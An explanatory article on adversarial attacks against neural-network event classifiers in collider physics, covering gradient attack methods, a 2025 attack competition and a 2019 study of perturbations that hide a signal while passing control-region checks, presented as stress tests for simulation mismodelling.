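# Adversarial attacks on neural event classifiers in particle-physics searches

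## How a collider search uses a neural network, and what an adversarial attack is

An adversarial attack on a neural event classifier is a small, deliberate change to the measurements of a particle collision that makes the network mistake one kind of collision for another. Particle physicists use these networks to pick out the few collisions that might have produced a new particle from the many that produced only known ones. They train the networks on simulated collisions, and no simulation reproduces the physics or the detector exactly. If a small change can reverse a network's decision, a small error in the simulation might do the same, and a search could then miss a real particle or wrongly rule it out. This concern motivates the research far more than fear of sabotage does.

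Most of these searches use data from the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), the proton collider at CERN near Geneva. Physicists call the record of one collision an event. The network receives each event as a list of features, which are measured quantities such as momentum or angle. Many features describe jets, the narrow sprays of particles that a quark, a gluon or a decaying heavy particle leaves in the detector.

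### From collision to event count

One search shows the whole procedure. In *Search for direct pair production of top squarks* (2026), the ATLAS Collaboration, which runs one of the LHC's large detectors, looked for top squarks, the heavy partners of the top quark predicted by supersymmetry. Collisions would produce them in pairs, and each would decay into a top quark and a neutralino, a particle that would escape the detector unseen. Physicists use "signal" for the process they are looking for and "background" for the known processes that resemble it. The main background here is the production of ordinary top-quark pairs, sometimes with a Z boson.

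The analysts first kept events with two electrons or muons of opposite charge and at least two jets, one of them showing signs of a bottom quark. They then trained six neural networks on simulated events, two for each of three ranges of the mass gap between the top squark and the neutralino. In each pair, one network was for events with one bottom-quark jet and the other for events with several. To simulate an event, one program generates the collision and its immediate products from theory, another turns the outgoing quarks and gluons into sprays of particles, and a third follows those particles through a model of the detector. Simulated events, unlike real ones, therefore come labeled as signal or background, and a network can learn from those labels.

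The features include the momenta and angles of the two leptons (electrons or muons) and of the two most energetic jets. They also include the missing transverse momentum, an imbalance caused by unseen particles. The analysts added quantities that physicists had designed for this kind of decay. One of these, a bound on the mass of two identical particles that each decay partly into something invisible, was among the two most useful features.

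For each event, the trained network returns a classifier score between 0 and 1, high for signal-like events. The analysts set a score threshold of 0.93 for the smallest mass gaps, 0.53 for medium ones and 0.44 for the largest, then counted the events that passed. In one test, which used only the highest-scoring events with a medium mass gap and one bottom-quark jet, they expected 13.2 ± 1.3 background events in the 2015–2018 data and found 21 events in total. Background alone would produce a count that high about 4% of the time. This is an excess of 1.75 standard deviations, and the usual standard for a discovery is five. The analysts made twelve such tests, some on overlapping events, so one fluctuation of this size is not surprising.

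The collaboration found no significant excess, so it used the counts to exclude top squarks lighter than about 1,060 GeV at 95% confidence, assuming a massless neutralino. An exclusion depends on a prediction of how many signal events would have passed the threshold if the particle existed. Analysts can compare simulated background with real background, but they have no sample of real top squarks on which to test the network.

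### Signal regions, control regions and blinding

Analysts look for the signal in a part of the data called the signal region. They check the simulation in control regions, which should hold almost no signal. In the top-squark search, the control regions contained events with low signal scores, and the expected signal share was generally below 1%. The analysts rescaled the simulated number of top-quark pairs to match the real number, by a factor of 0.91 for medium mass gaps in the 2015–2018 data. They then tested the corrected prediction in validation regions, which contained events with scores between those of the control and signal regions. The prediction matched the data well, except in one region of the 2022–2023 data with an excess of more than two standard deviations. The analysts studied those events more closely and found nothing odd.

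Searches now commonly use a neural network's output to define their analysis regions. In *Search for Higgs boson production in association with another Higgs* (2026), the output defines the signal, validation and control regions, and *Search for associated production of a Higgs boson and two vector bosons* (2026) describes a similar use of network classifiers. This is efficient, but it means the control region contains the events to which the network gives low scores, so good agreement there is only indirect evidence about the events with high scores.

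Analysts also avoid looking at data in the signal region until they have fixed the features, the network, the threshold and the uncertainties. This practice, called blinding, stops them from shifting the threshold, even unintentionally, to a place where a chance fluctuation looks like a discovery. In *AI Safety for High Energy Physics*, the study that applied adversarial attacks to this workflow, Nachman and Shimmin (2019) give the example of analysts who look only at scores where they expect less than 10% of the signal and leave the rest for the end.

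Any remaining uncertainty about the detector, the theory or the simulation is included in the result as a systematic uncertainty. To estimate it, the top-squark analysts varied the energy scale and resolution of the jets, changed settings in the theory calculations, and compared two programs, Pythia and Herwig, that model jet formation differently. The total was 10% to 23% of the expected background in the 2015–2018 signal regions. An estimate like this covers only the errors that analysts thought to vary, so it may miss some mismodelling, which is physicists' term for any difference between simulated and real events.

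### What a classifier adds to a search

If a selection is expected to contain S signal events and B background events, S/√B is a rough measure of its power. The background count fluctuates by about √B by chance, so the ratio gives the expected excess in standard deviations. Nachman and Shimmin note that the formula holds when the counts are large and the signal is much smaller than the background.

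If a search has 100 signal events among 10,000 background events, the significance is 100/√10,000 = 1, which is too low to reveal the signal. A classifier that keeps 60% of the signal and 4% of the background leaves 60 signal events among 400 background events, raising the significance to 60/√400 = 3. The fraction of signal events that pass is the signal efficiency, ε_S, and the fraction of background events that pass is the background efficiency, ε_B. The classifier multiplies the significance by ε_S/√ε_B, which here is 0.6/0.2 = 3.

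In the same example, if the simulation is mismodelled so that real signal events score slightly lower than simulated ones, and 45% pass instead of 60%, the true significance is 2.25. The analysts would still believe it is 3, and if they saw no excess, they would exclude more than their data justify.

The formula is only a rough guide when counts are small. In the top-squark test, the 21 events exceed the expected 13.2 by 7.8, so the formula gives 7.8/√13.2, or about 2.1. The collaboration's fuller calculation, which allows for the small counts and the uncertainty on the background, gave 1.75.

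The working point in a real search is similar to the invented one. In *Search for pair-produced vector-like T-quarks decaying into Ht final states* (2026), the ATLAS Collaboration used a network with 30 input features to look for another hypothetical heavy relative of the top quark. Requiring a score above 0.81 kept 79% of the signal events in which both T-quarks decay to a Higgs boson and a top quark, and fewer than 5% of background events. According to the formula, this requirement multiplies the significance by at least 3.5.

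Signal efficiency depends on the threshold. To compare whole networks, physicists plot signal efficiency against background efficiency for every threshold and take the area under the curve (AUC). The AUC equals the probability that a randomly chosen signal event scores higher than a randomly chosen background event. A value of 0.5 means guessing, and 1 means perfect separation. The T-quark analysts chose their network's design by maximising the AUC. However, a search uses only one or a few thresholds, and two networks with the same AUC can perform differently at those thresholds.

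### What the usual checks can and cannot see

Before analysts trust a network, they compare simulation with data. *Shapes are not enough* (Bechtle, Flek and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual checks. Analysts compare the marginal distribution of each feature (its distribution taken alone) and the linear correlation between each pair of features. They may add a few two-dimensional plots, and they usually compare the classifier score in validation regions. The analysts in the T-quark search did much of this, checking the input features and the score against data in both a broad sample and the sample they had trained on.

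These checks are serious, and Bechtle and colleagues count hundreds of separate studies of particular sources of error alongside them. The discovery of the Higgs boson relied on such methods. In *Uncovering Hidden Systematics in Neural Network Models for High Energy Physics*, Flek, Jungs and colleagues (2026) point out that the standard workflow rests on the assumption that agreement in the checked quantities guarantees reliable behaviour everywhere else. That assumption worked well enough for simple classifiers, but it does not necessarily hold for a neural network, whose advantage comes from using relations among many features at once.

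A toy example with three features, each either high or low, shows why. Suppose every simulated event has an odd number of highs, every real event has an even number, and the four possible combinations in each sample are equally common. Each feature is then high half the time in both samples, and each pair of features shows the same combinations in the same proportions. All the marginal distributions and pairwise correlations agree, yet no simulated event matches a real one. A network that had learned to use the odd-or-even pattern would fail completely on real data.

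Real mismodelling is surely milder than this, but the number of feature combinations it could affect grows very fast with the number of features. Thirty features have 30 marginal distributions and 435 pairs, which a team can inspect. Splitting each feature into just high and low gives more than a billion combinations, while one of the control regions in the top-squark search held 219 events. Networks that use the individual particles of a jet have an even larger input space. Nachman and Shimmin's networks take up to 64 particles, with three numbers for each.

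Comparing the classifier score with data helps more than comparing any single marginal distribution, because the score depends on all the features together. Like other checks in control regions, it is limited because, as Bechtle and colleagues argue, the signal region may have different errors from the control regions.

Varying the simulation is the other safeguard. In the T-quark search, the analysts compared two simulations of top-quark pairs with extra bottom quarks, which differ in the stage of the calculation at which the bottom quarks enter. The resulting uncertainty reached 67% in one of the most signal-like regions. The collaboration attributed this partly to limited statistics and partly to the network's susceptibility to small changes in the events' momenta and angles. The effect on the final limits was negligible because the region held few events, but small differences between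 two reasonable simulations had visibly changed the network's output. Nachman and Shimmin doubt that the difference between two such programs, neither of them chosen for the purpose, can represent every way in which a simulation might be wrong.

### Adversarial examples, from images to collisions

The idea of searching for the most damaging small change comes from image recognition. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues took images that a network labelled correctly and computed the smallest alteration that would change the label. The alterations were too faint to see, but they made AlexNet, a leading image network of the time, label a series of unrelated pictures as ostriches. The researchers called such altered inputs adversarial examples.

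Two findings about adversarial examples matter for physics. First, many of the examples also misled networks with a different design or different training data, so the weakness is not just an accident of one training run. In tests on handwritten digits, the error rate on examples made for another network ranged from 2% to 87%. Second, random noise strong enough to make the digits hardly readable still left about half of the classifications correct, while deliberately chosen changes about one-sixteenth as large left none correct.

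*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) offered a simple arithmetic explanation of why small changes to an input can alter a network's output. If a score is the sum of 100 features, each with a weight of +1 or −1, shifting every feature by 0.01 in the direction of its weight moves the score by 1. Shifting each feature by 0.01 in a random direction typically moves the score by only 0.1, because most of the shifts cancel. This gap widens as the number of features grows. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks behave enough like such sums to have the same weakness, and they built a fast attack that uses the network's gradients to find the harmful direction. On one photograph, changes no larger than the smallest brightness step of an ordinary digital image altered the network's label.

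This matters for estimating uncertainties. To allow for imperfect knowledge of the jet-mass resolution, for instance, the T-quark analysts randomly smeared the simulated jet masses. Random smearing is a much weaker test of a network than a coordinated shift of the same size.

Image researchers have not solved the problem since. *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* (2025) calls progress slow even against small image changes. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) includes measurements of eleven classifiers built to resist attack, which label 70% to 79% of ordinary images correctly but only 39% to 54% of attacked ones. Resistance also reduces accuracy on unaltered images. In *VanillaBench* (2026), the ten most robust models on each image test score between 4.6 and 15.1 percentage points lower on these images than a typical ordinary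 model.

In particle physics, the attacker alters the features of an event. The usual measure of success is the fooling ratio, which is the fraction of events whose predicted class changes under the attack. Papers differ on which events they count.

### Mismodelling or tampering

A successful attack on a physics network can raise two separate concerns. One is deliberate tampering, in which a person alters data, simulated events or software to create or hide a result. The other is unknown mismodelling, where the attack stands in for errors that nobody intended. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide for machine-learning researchers, also lists security and worst-case testing as separate reasons to study attacks. The risk of tampering depends on who has access to the data and the network and whether anyone would notice, while the risk from mismodelling depends on whether a detector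 or simulation could plausibly go wrong in the way the attack requires.

The physics literature is almost entirely about mismodelling. Nachman and Shimmin imagine a demon that sits between the collision and its measurement and confuses the network as inconspicuously as possible, but they note that no such demon exists. Bechtle and colleagues say that robustness is generally not security-critical in high-energy physics. In *MiniFool*, Flek, Janik and colleagues (2025) associate the safety problem with commercial and financial uses, and treat attacks in physics as a tool for testing networks against subtle errors in instrument modelling.

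Used in this way, an attack is a stress test. It searches for the worst allowed direction, and there is no reason to expect a simulation error to point in that direction. Flek, Jungs and colleagues therefore describe the loss of performance under attack as an envelope within an assumed set of uncertainties, and say that it does not imply an actual bias in nature.

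## How gradient attacks flip the label of a collision event

Attackers calculate the most damaging small change to an event from the network's gradient, which training also uses. Trial and error would not find this change, because there are more than 10⁵⁵ ways to choose whether each of 184 features goes up or down.

### The fast gradient sign method

The loss measures how wrong the network is about each event. For a network with two classes, it is usually minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the true class. A signal event with a score of 0.9 has a loss of 0.11, and one with a score of 0.1 has a loss of 2.3. Training adjusts the network's weights to lower the loss, while an attack keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the event's features to raise it.

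Write the event's features as x, its true class as y and the loss as J. If each feature xᵢ changes by a small amount δᵢ, the loss becomes approximately

J(x + δ) ≈ J(x) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + gₙδₙ

where gᵢ is the gradient for feature i, meaning the rate at which the loss rises as that feature rises. Suppose that no feature may change by more than ε. (This ε limits the attack and has nothing to do with the efficiencies ε_S and ε_B.) Each term is largest when its feature moves by the full ε, upwards if gᵢ is positive and downwards if it is negative. Doing this for every feature gives

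x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ)

where ∇ₓJ is the list of all the gradients. This is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), the fast attack that Goodfellow and colleagues built. It raises the loss by about ε(|g₁| + … + |gₙ|). A feature with little influence moves as far as one with a lot, because the limit applies to each feature separately. One backward pass through the network gives all the gradients at once, so the attack is very cheap.

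Logistic regression computes a weighted sum of the features and maps it to a score between 0 and 1. For this model, FGSM finds exactly the change within the limit that increases the loss most. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a logistic regression model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. It misclassified 1.6% of ordinary images and 99% of attacked ones, with ε set to a quarter of the full brightness range.

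### Why many features make small changes enough

In the same model, let the weighted sum be z = Σwᵢxᵢ + b, where b is a constant, and let the score be 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), so that z = 0 gives a score of 0.5. To make a signal event look like background, the attack moves every feature by ε against the sign of its weight. These small shifts add up and lower the sum by ε Σ|wᵢ|, or εn|w| when all n weights have the same size |w|. In that case, random noise that moves each feature by ε up or down typically shifts the sum by only ε√n |w|, which is √n times less.

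With 184 features, |w| = 0.1 and ε = 0.05, the attack lowers the sum by 184 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.92. If analysts have rescaled every feature to a standard deviation of 1, each feature moves by one-twentieth of a standard deviation. Noise typically shifts the sum by 0.05 × √184 × 0.1, or about 0.07, in either direction. An event with a sum of 0.5 has a score of 0.62. The attack lowers its sum to −0.42 and its score to 0.40, which changes its label from signal to background if the threshold is 0.5. Noise would typically leave the score between 0.61 and 0.64.

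The effect depends heavily on the number of features. Here is the same event with the same weights and ε, but with fewer features:

| Features | Shift from the attack | Typical shift from noise | Score after the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.15 | 0.03 | 0.59 |
| 87 | 0.44 | 0.05 | 0.52 |
| 184 | 0.92 | 0.07 | 0.40 |

A real network with fewer features would probably give each one more weight, so the difference in practice is likely to be smaller than this.

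Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers*, proved more generally that for a point near a locally flat decision boundary, the chance that a random change flips the label shrinks exponentially as the number of features grows. They also trained networks to separate pairs of classes of small colour photographs. In a typical pair, gradient attacks could flip the labels of about 90% of the test images. The researchers then tested each of those images with 2,000 random changes, up to five times as large as the smallest successful attack they had found. Only 2.6% of the images changed label at least once. With changes up to ten times as large, 41% did.

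Those images have 3,072 inputs each, far more than most event classifiers, so the gap between chosen and random changes should be narrower in physics. Sutton and colleagues also found that random changes do flip labels when typical data points lie very close to the boundary. This could matter in a search, because signal and background overlap and many events may score near the threshold.

### Repeating the step

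Unlike a single weighted sum, many networks consist of units that behave linearly only over a limited range, so the gradient changes as the event's input features change. One large step can move the event beyond the region where the original gradient is accurate, and the loss may then rise less than expected or even fall.

An obvious remedy is to take smaller steps and recalculate the gradient after each one. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, introduced this version of FGSM, which researchers now usually call projected gradient descent (PGD). Each step is

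xₜ₊₁ = clip(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓJ(xₜ, y)))

where α is the step size. The clip operation checks whether any feature has moved more than ε from its original value and, if so, brings it back to the limit. With ε = 0.05 and α = 0.01, a feature whose gradient keeps the same sign reaches its limit after five steps and stays there. If the sign reverses after two steps, the feature turns back.

Kurakin and colleagues compared the two methods on 50,000 photographs, with pixel brightness ranging from 0 to 255. FGSM halved the network's accuracy with an ε of 2, but larger values lowered it little further until ε passed 32, when the changes began to destroy the pictures. Repeated small steps fooled the network more often than FGSM did for any ε below 48.

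Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, started PGD from random points within the allowed range because a single starting point might lead to a poor result. For each of several images, they ran it from 100,000 starting points. The runs ended at widely separated points but with very similar losses, so they conjectured that no other attack based only on gradients would do much better. Their evidence comes from image networks, and they accept that isolated, more damaging points could exist. Withstanding PGD is therefore a hard test for a network to pass, but it does not prove the network safe.

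### Searching for the smallest sufficient change

FGSM and PGD limit the size of the change to an event and try to maximize the classifier's loss within that limit. Other attacks search for the smallest change that flips the label, and the size of that change measures how close the event is to the decision boundary.

DeepFool treats the network as linear around the event, calculates the shortest path to the boundary, moves the event there and repeats until the label changes. If the score is a weighted sum, one step is enough, and the distance is |z|/√(Σwᵢ²). In the 184-feature example, DeepFool would move each feature by about 0.027, roughly half as far as FGSM did.

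In *DeepFool*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015) found that their method's changes were about five times smaller than FGSM's on small images and more than ten times smaller on large photographs. The comparison favours DeepFool somewhat because they measured straight-line distance, which DeepFool tries to minimise and FGSM does not. They also gave FGSM a single ε for each network, large enough to fool it on 90% of the images, although many images would have needed less. On some datasets, however, they found that FGSM could not flip the label of every image even with a very large ε. DeepFool does not guarantee the smallest possible change.

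The Carlini–Wagner attack, introduced in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), combines both aims in one quantity and minimises it:

size of δ + c · f(x + δ)

The function f is positive while the network still gives the old label and falls to zero once the label has changed. The constant c sets the weight given to flipping the label relative to keeping the change small. If c is too small, the attack barely alters the input and the label stays the same. If c is too large, the label flips but the change is bigger than necessary. The attack therefore tries different values of c and keeps the smallest one that flips the label.

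Which change counts as smallest depends on how the attacker measures distance. The L∞ distance is the largest change to any one feature, L2 is the straight-line distance, L1 is the sum of the sizes of all the changes, and L0 is the number of features that change. A slight miscalibration across the whole detector resembles a small L∞ change, while one badly wrong measurement resembles a small L0 change.

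### What collider data demand

Images are more convenient to attack than collision data because all the pixels share one scale and almost any combination of pixel values is a valid image. A collision event might include a momentum of 200 GeV, an angle of 1.2 radians and a count of four tracks, and adding 0.05 to all three makes little sense.

In *Improving Robustness of Jet Tagging Algorithms with Adversarial Training*, Stein, Coubez and colleagues (2022) adapted the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) to jet data. They attacked a network that predicts whether a jet came from a bottom quark, a charm quark, or a lighter quark or gluon. The network resembles those in use at the LHC, and they trained and tested it on about 11.5 million simulated jets. Its 184 input features include measurements of up to six particle tracks and quantities calculated from the whole jet.

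Every feature was first rescaled to a standard deviation of 1, so that ε has the same meaning for momenta and angles. A small fraction of a standard deviation can still be a large change to a small value, so each change was also capped at 25% of the feature's original value. For example, if a momentum has a standard deviation of 40 GeV, an attack with ε = 0.05 can shift it by up to 2 GeV. A momentum of 100 GeV can change by the full 2 GeV, but one of 4 GeV can change by only 1 GeV. The cap also prevents any change to a feature whose value is exactly zero.

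The attack does not change integer features, because a value such as 4.05 tracks is impossible. It also does not change the default values that fill the empty places when a jet has fewer than six tracks. These defaults lie just below the feature's normal range, and a slightly shifted default would have no physical meaning.

These rules do not keep derived features consistent with the tracks they are calculated from. If a jet has three tracks with momenta of 10, 20 and 30 GeV, a feature that adds them up must equal 60 GeV. FGSM treats the total as an independent feature, so it might raise all three momenta and lower their total. Stein and colleagues did not recalculate the derived features after changing the tracks, and they acknowledge that the attack does not fully account for correlations. Some of the altered jets are probably impossible. Nachman and Shimmin avoided this by altering the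 momenta of the particles in a jet and then calculating the other quantities from them.

With ε = 0.05, the attack on the jet network reduced the AUC for distinguishing bottom jets and light jets from 0.946 to 0.883. At the threshold that lets through 1% of light jets, the share of bottom jets passing fell from 73% to 60%. A realistic simulation error might do less harm, because it could not produce inconsistent jets. However, Stein and colleagues used only a single step, and they note that FGSM does not necessarily find the worst case.

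The changes also followed a physical pattern. Particles containing a bottom quark travel a short distance before they decay, so the tracks from the decay often miss the collision point. The signed impact parameter measures this displacement and tends to be more positive for bottom jets. In a separate test with ε = 0.1 and no cap, the attack moved light jets towards positive values and bottom jets towards negative ones. At least part of the network's weakness therefore lies in a feature that helps identify bottom jets, so analysts could not remove the weakness simply by discarding meaningless inputs.

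### What the attacker knows, and why attacks transfer

All these attacks need the network's gradients. The US standards agency NIST (2025) classifies attacks by how much the attacker knows. A white-box attacker knows everything about the network, including its weights. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about it, but may be able to submit inputs and see the outputs. A grey-box attacker is in between. For event classifiers, the main grey-box case is an attacker who knows the network's design and training data but not its weights.

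An attacker who doesn't have the target network's weights can train a similar network, attack that one, and use the altered events on the target. This works only if the attack transfers from one network to the other. In the 184-feature example, a second network might have weights of the same size, but with only four-fifths of them matching the first network's in sign. The shifts that worked on the first network would then lower the second network's sum for 80% of the features and raise it for the other 20%. The sum would fall by 0.92 × (0.8 − 0.2), or about 0.55, instead of 0.92, which is still enough to lower the score from 0.62 to 0.49. If only half the signs matched, the effects of the shifts would cancel.

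Goodfellow and colleagues argue that attacks transfer because networks trained for the same task learn similar weights, so changing an input in a direction that fools one network often fools another. To test this, they gave a simple linear classifier altered digits that had fooled a deep network. When both models were wrong, they chose the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time. The researchers also averaged the outputs of twelve networks trained from different random starting points. An attack designed for just one of the twelve produced an error rate of 87.9%, against 91.1% for an attack designed for the whole group.

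Attacks do not reliably transfer between networks, and Szegedy and colleagues found a wide range of error rates when they tested transfer on handwritten digits. Attacks also tend to be weaker without the target's gradients. Mądry and colleagues trained one network to resist attacks, and it classified 46% of small photographs correctly under a white-box attack but more than 64% under attacks transferred from other networks. Stein and colleagues point out that the jets that most damage one network's performance may not confuse another, so they created new altered jets for every network they tested.

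Physicists who test their own network have its weights, so white-box attacks are the natural choice. Whether an attack also fools other networks still matters for studying mismodelling. A flaw in the simulation stays the same whichever network the analysts train, so changes that fool many networks represent it better than changes that fool only one. Retraining the network, or checking the result with a second one, would be less likely to expose a flaw that affects many networks.

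### The 2025 attack competition

The Colliding with Adversaries competition showed how little an attacker may need to change when the changes don't have to follow physical rules. Four researchers at the University of Bonn organised it for ECML-PKDD 2025, a European machine-learning conference. In their announcement in ECML-PKDD's *Discovery Challenges*, they noted that attacks on tabular data, which is common in medicine and particle physics, had received less attention than attacks on images or text. One task was to attack a given network, and the other was to build one that resists attacks.

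The organisers used simulated data from CMS, another large LHC experiment. The network had to separate events with a pair of top quarks from events with a pair of W bosons. Its 87 features described the transverse momentum and direction of the 30 particles with the highest transverse momentum in a jet. The design came from TopoDNN, an existing network for recognising jets from top quarks. Competitors received the trained network and 5,000 events that it had classified correctly.

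The score was

S = FR · e^(−20D)

where FR is the fooling ratio, here the fraction of originally correct events that the network gets wrong after the attack. D is the average L1 distance between the original and altered versions of the events that fooled it. Fooling every event with an average distance of 0.01 would score 0.82, and cutting that distance to 0.001 would raise the score to 0.98.

In *Colliding with Adversaries at ECML-PKDD 2025 Adversarial Attack Competition 1st Prize Solution*, Stefanopoulos and Voskou (2025) describe altering each event by gradient descent with two alternating goals. While the network still gave the right label, they changed the features to increase the loss. Once the label flipped, they reduced the L1 distance instead, returning to the first goal if the label flipped back. A few extra steps at the end ensured that events right at the boundary ended up on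 the wrong side.

They ran this process 20 times in parallel and repeated it for up to 150 rounds, keeping the smallest successful change to each event. The runs had different step sizes and starting points. Some began from the original event or the best altered version so far, and others from a random mixture of the two. Ten of the 20 used a mixture of the original event and a randomly chosen event of the opposite class. The label must change somewhere on the line between two such events, so the mixture gave the attack a useful direction when the local gradient did not. This helped most with the events that were hardest to flip.

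The basic gradient method scored 0.934, just below the second-placed team's result. One round with the varied starting points raised the score to 0.956. The full method reached 0.976 and fooled the network on all 5,000 events, with an average distance of about 0.0012 in the units of the preprocessed features. Since the score cannot exceed the fooling ratio, the second-placed team must have fooled the network on more than 93% of events.

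The full attack can take several hours, and Stefanopoulos and Voskou warn that it may not work on other networks. The attack's success is also weak evidence about simulation errors. The score did not account for whether the altered events were physically plausible, and the method chose a separate change for each event, whereas a flaw in a simulation would usually affect many events similarly.

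## Hiding a signal from a jet classifier: the 2019 study

Six years before the Bonn competition, Nachman and Shimmin built an attack that more closely resembles a flaw in a simulation. It changes every jet, signal or background, by the same rule and leaves the background looking normal. Later work built on their study, *AI Safety for High Energy Physics*. Stein and colleagues, for example, adopted its idea of using attacks to represent simulation errors that the usual checks miss.

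### One task, two networks

The task was to recognise jets from Z bosons. A Z boson has a mass of about 91 GeV and usually decays into two quarks, each of which produces a spray of particles. If the boson is moving fast enough, the two sprays overlap and form a single wide jet that can look much like an ordinary jet from one quark or gluon. Physicists call such a boson "boosted".

Nachman and Shimmin simulated collisions that produce a Z boson and an energetic photon as signal, and collisions that produce ordinary jets as background. From each event they took only the jet with the highest transverse momentum. They required it to have a transverse momentum above 300 GeV, a mass above 50 GeV and at least three particles. (These "particles" are really energy deposits in the simulated detector.)

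The 2019 study used two networks trained on the same jets. The four-feature network uses quantities that physicists designed or chose: the jet's transverse momentum, its direction relative to the beam, its mass, and D₂, which measures whether the jet's energy sits in two clumps. The particle network uses the transverse momentum and two direction coordinates of up to 64 particles from each jet, giving it up to 192 inputs. It is a Particle Flow Network, which processes each particle separately, adds up the results and classifies the jet from the sum. Because the order of the particles doesn't affect the sum, an attack cannot succeed by shuffling them.

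The four-feature network calculates its features from the particles in its own first layer, so an attack on either network alters particles.

The particle network separated the jets better, with an AUC of 0.88 compared with 0.79 for the four-feature network. To estimate the effect on a search, Nachman and Shimmin calculated the factor ε_S/√ε_B, which they called the relative discovery significance, at every score threshold. A classifier is worth using only if this factor exceeds 1. At the best threshold, it was about 2.5 for the particle network and 1.5 for the four-feature network. A signal expected at 2 standard deviations without a classifier would therefore reach about 5 with the particle network but only about 3 with the four-feature network.

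### Altering signal jets one at a time

Nachman and Shimmin first attacked both networks with ten steps of FGSM. Each step raised or lowered every particle's transverse momentum by 0.1% and each direction coordinate by 0.001, whichever made the jet look more like background. After ten steps, no momentum had changed by more than about 1% and no coordinate by more than 0.01. They chose these limits to keep the changes small compared with the detector's resolution.

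Such small changes matter even to a network that relies on the jet's mass, as a rough estimate shows. Suppose a Z boson produces two sprays, each with 200 GeV of transverse momentum. The jet's mass is roughly 200 GeV times the angular distance between the sprays, so a mass of 91 GeV needs a distance of 0.455. If the attack moves every particle in each spray by 0.01 towards the other spray, the distance falls to 0.435 and the mass to 87 GeV.

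Random shifts of the same size would mostly cancel out. With 20 equally energetic particles in each spray, they would typically change the mass by only about 0.6 GeV. Nachman and Shimmin plotted the effect of random changes alongside both their attacks but gave no percentage for it.

The repeated FGSM attack reduced the relative discovery significance of both networks by about 30%. It also shifted the four-feature network's best threshold, so analysts who kept the threshold chosen from the original simulation would have had a relative significance below 1, which is worse than using no classifier.

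Of the jet features that Nachman and Shimmin examined, the mass changed most, but an attack does not need to change it much. In a January 2020 talk, they showed a gradient attack on a single jet with a transverse momentum of 2 TeV. The attack raised the network's signal probability from 42% to 79% but lowered the jet's mass only from 143 to 142 GeV.

Nachman and Shimmin considered the FGSM test too artificial to represent mismodelling. It altered only signal jets, whereas a flaw in a detector model would affect background jets too. It also did not require the features that analysts check to stay the same.

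### Training a network to alter every jet

The more realistic attack represents a difference between the simulated detector and the real one. Nachman and Shimmin looked for the most harmful difference that would still pass the usual checks.

Nachman and Shimmin trained another neural network, g, to alter jets. Given a jet J, g produces an altered jet g(J), which goes to the classifier f. The classifier's weights stay fixed while g learns. The changes are limited to 2% for each transverse momentum and 0.02 for each direction coordinate. They trained a separate g against each classifier.

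During training, g has one goal for signal jets and another for background jets. For signal jets, it minimises

L_signal = −log(1 − f(g(J)))

This is the usual loss with background as the target label, so it falls as the altered jet's score falls. (The paper prints this formula without the minus sign, which would reward the opposite behaviour. Its formula for FGSM has the same slip.)

For background jets, the attacking network minimises

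L_background = λ₁(f(J) − f(g(J)))² + λ₂(m(J) − m(g(J)))² + λ₃(p(J) − p(g(J)))²

where m is the jet's mass and p its transverse momentum. The λ₁ term penalises any change to the classifier score of a background jet. Without it, the attack might shift the background scores, and analysts would notice the difference in a control region. The λ₂ and λ₃ terms do the same for mass and transverse momentum, which analysts would also plot. Raising a λ makes the attack less noticeable in that quantity but usually less damaging.

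None of these penalties applies to signal jets, whose masses can change freely within the 2% and 0.02 limits. The class labels are used only during training. Afterwards, g applies the same learned rule to every jet, without using its label. It can degrade the classification of signal but not background only because the two kinds of jet have different patterns of particles.

Nachman and Shimmin adjusted the λs and accepted an attack only if the background distributions stayed close to the originals. They measured closeness with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, and allowed values up to 0.04 for mass and transverse momentum and 0.02 for the classifier score. A value of 0.04 for mass means the fraction of jets below any given mass changes by at most four percentage points.

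They set these limits by judgement, and noted that in a real analysis the limits would depend on the amount of data and the known uncertainties. By the standard formula, a gap of 0.04 becomes detectable at 95% confidence with about 1,200 jets, if the simulation has no uncertainty of its own. An attack that reached these limits could therefore go undetected in a small control region but not in a very large one, unless other uncertainties were large enough to mask the difference.

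### A hidden loss of sensitivity

Nachman and Shimmin tested whether analysts would notice the attack by treating altered background jets as real data and comparing them with the original simulation in a low-score control region. For the attack on the particle network, they compared three distributions using χ², which divides each difference between two histograms by its expected fluctuation, then sums the squares. If the histograms differ only by chance, χ² should be close to the number of degrees of freedom, which is roughly the number of bins.

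| Distribution | χ² / degrees of freedom | Chance of a worse match from fluctuations alone |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier score | 14.7 / 14 | 40% |
| Jet transverse momentum | 25.0 / 40 | 97% |
| Jet mass | 37.8 / 40 | 57% |

No analyst would have seen a problem in these comparisons, but outside the control region the attack had noticeably changed the scores and masses of the signal jets. At the threshold that looked best in the original simulation, the particle network's relative discovery significance was about 25% lower than expected.

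The loss for the four-feature network was about 15% in the paper and about 8% in the talk three months later. On either figure, this network was less vulnerable. Nachman and Shimmin expected this because the network depends heavily on the jet's mass, which the attack had to leave almost unchanged for background jets.

If analysts expected a signal at 5 standard deviations, the usual standard for a discovery, a 25% loss of significance would leave them with 3.75. Signal and background both grow in proportion to the amount of data, so S/√B grows with the square root of that amount. Recovering the lost significance would therefore take (1/0.75)², or about 1.8, times as much data. A 15% loss would reduce the expected significance to 4.25, and recovery would take about 1.4 times as much data.

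Even so, the particle network remained the better classifier. Applying the percentage losses to the best values before the attacks gives these approximate factors:

| | Four-feature network | Particle network |
|---|---|---|
| Before any attack | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| After repeated FGSM | 1.1 | 1.8 |
| After the attacking network | 1.3 | 1.9 |

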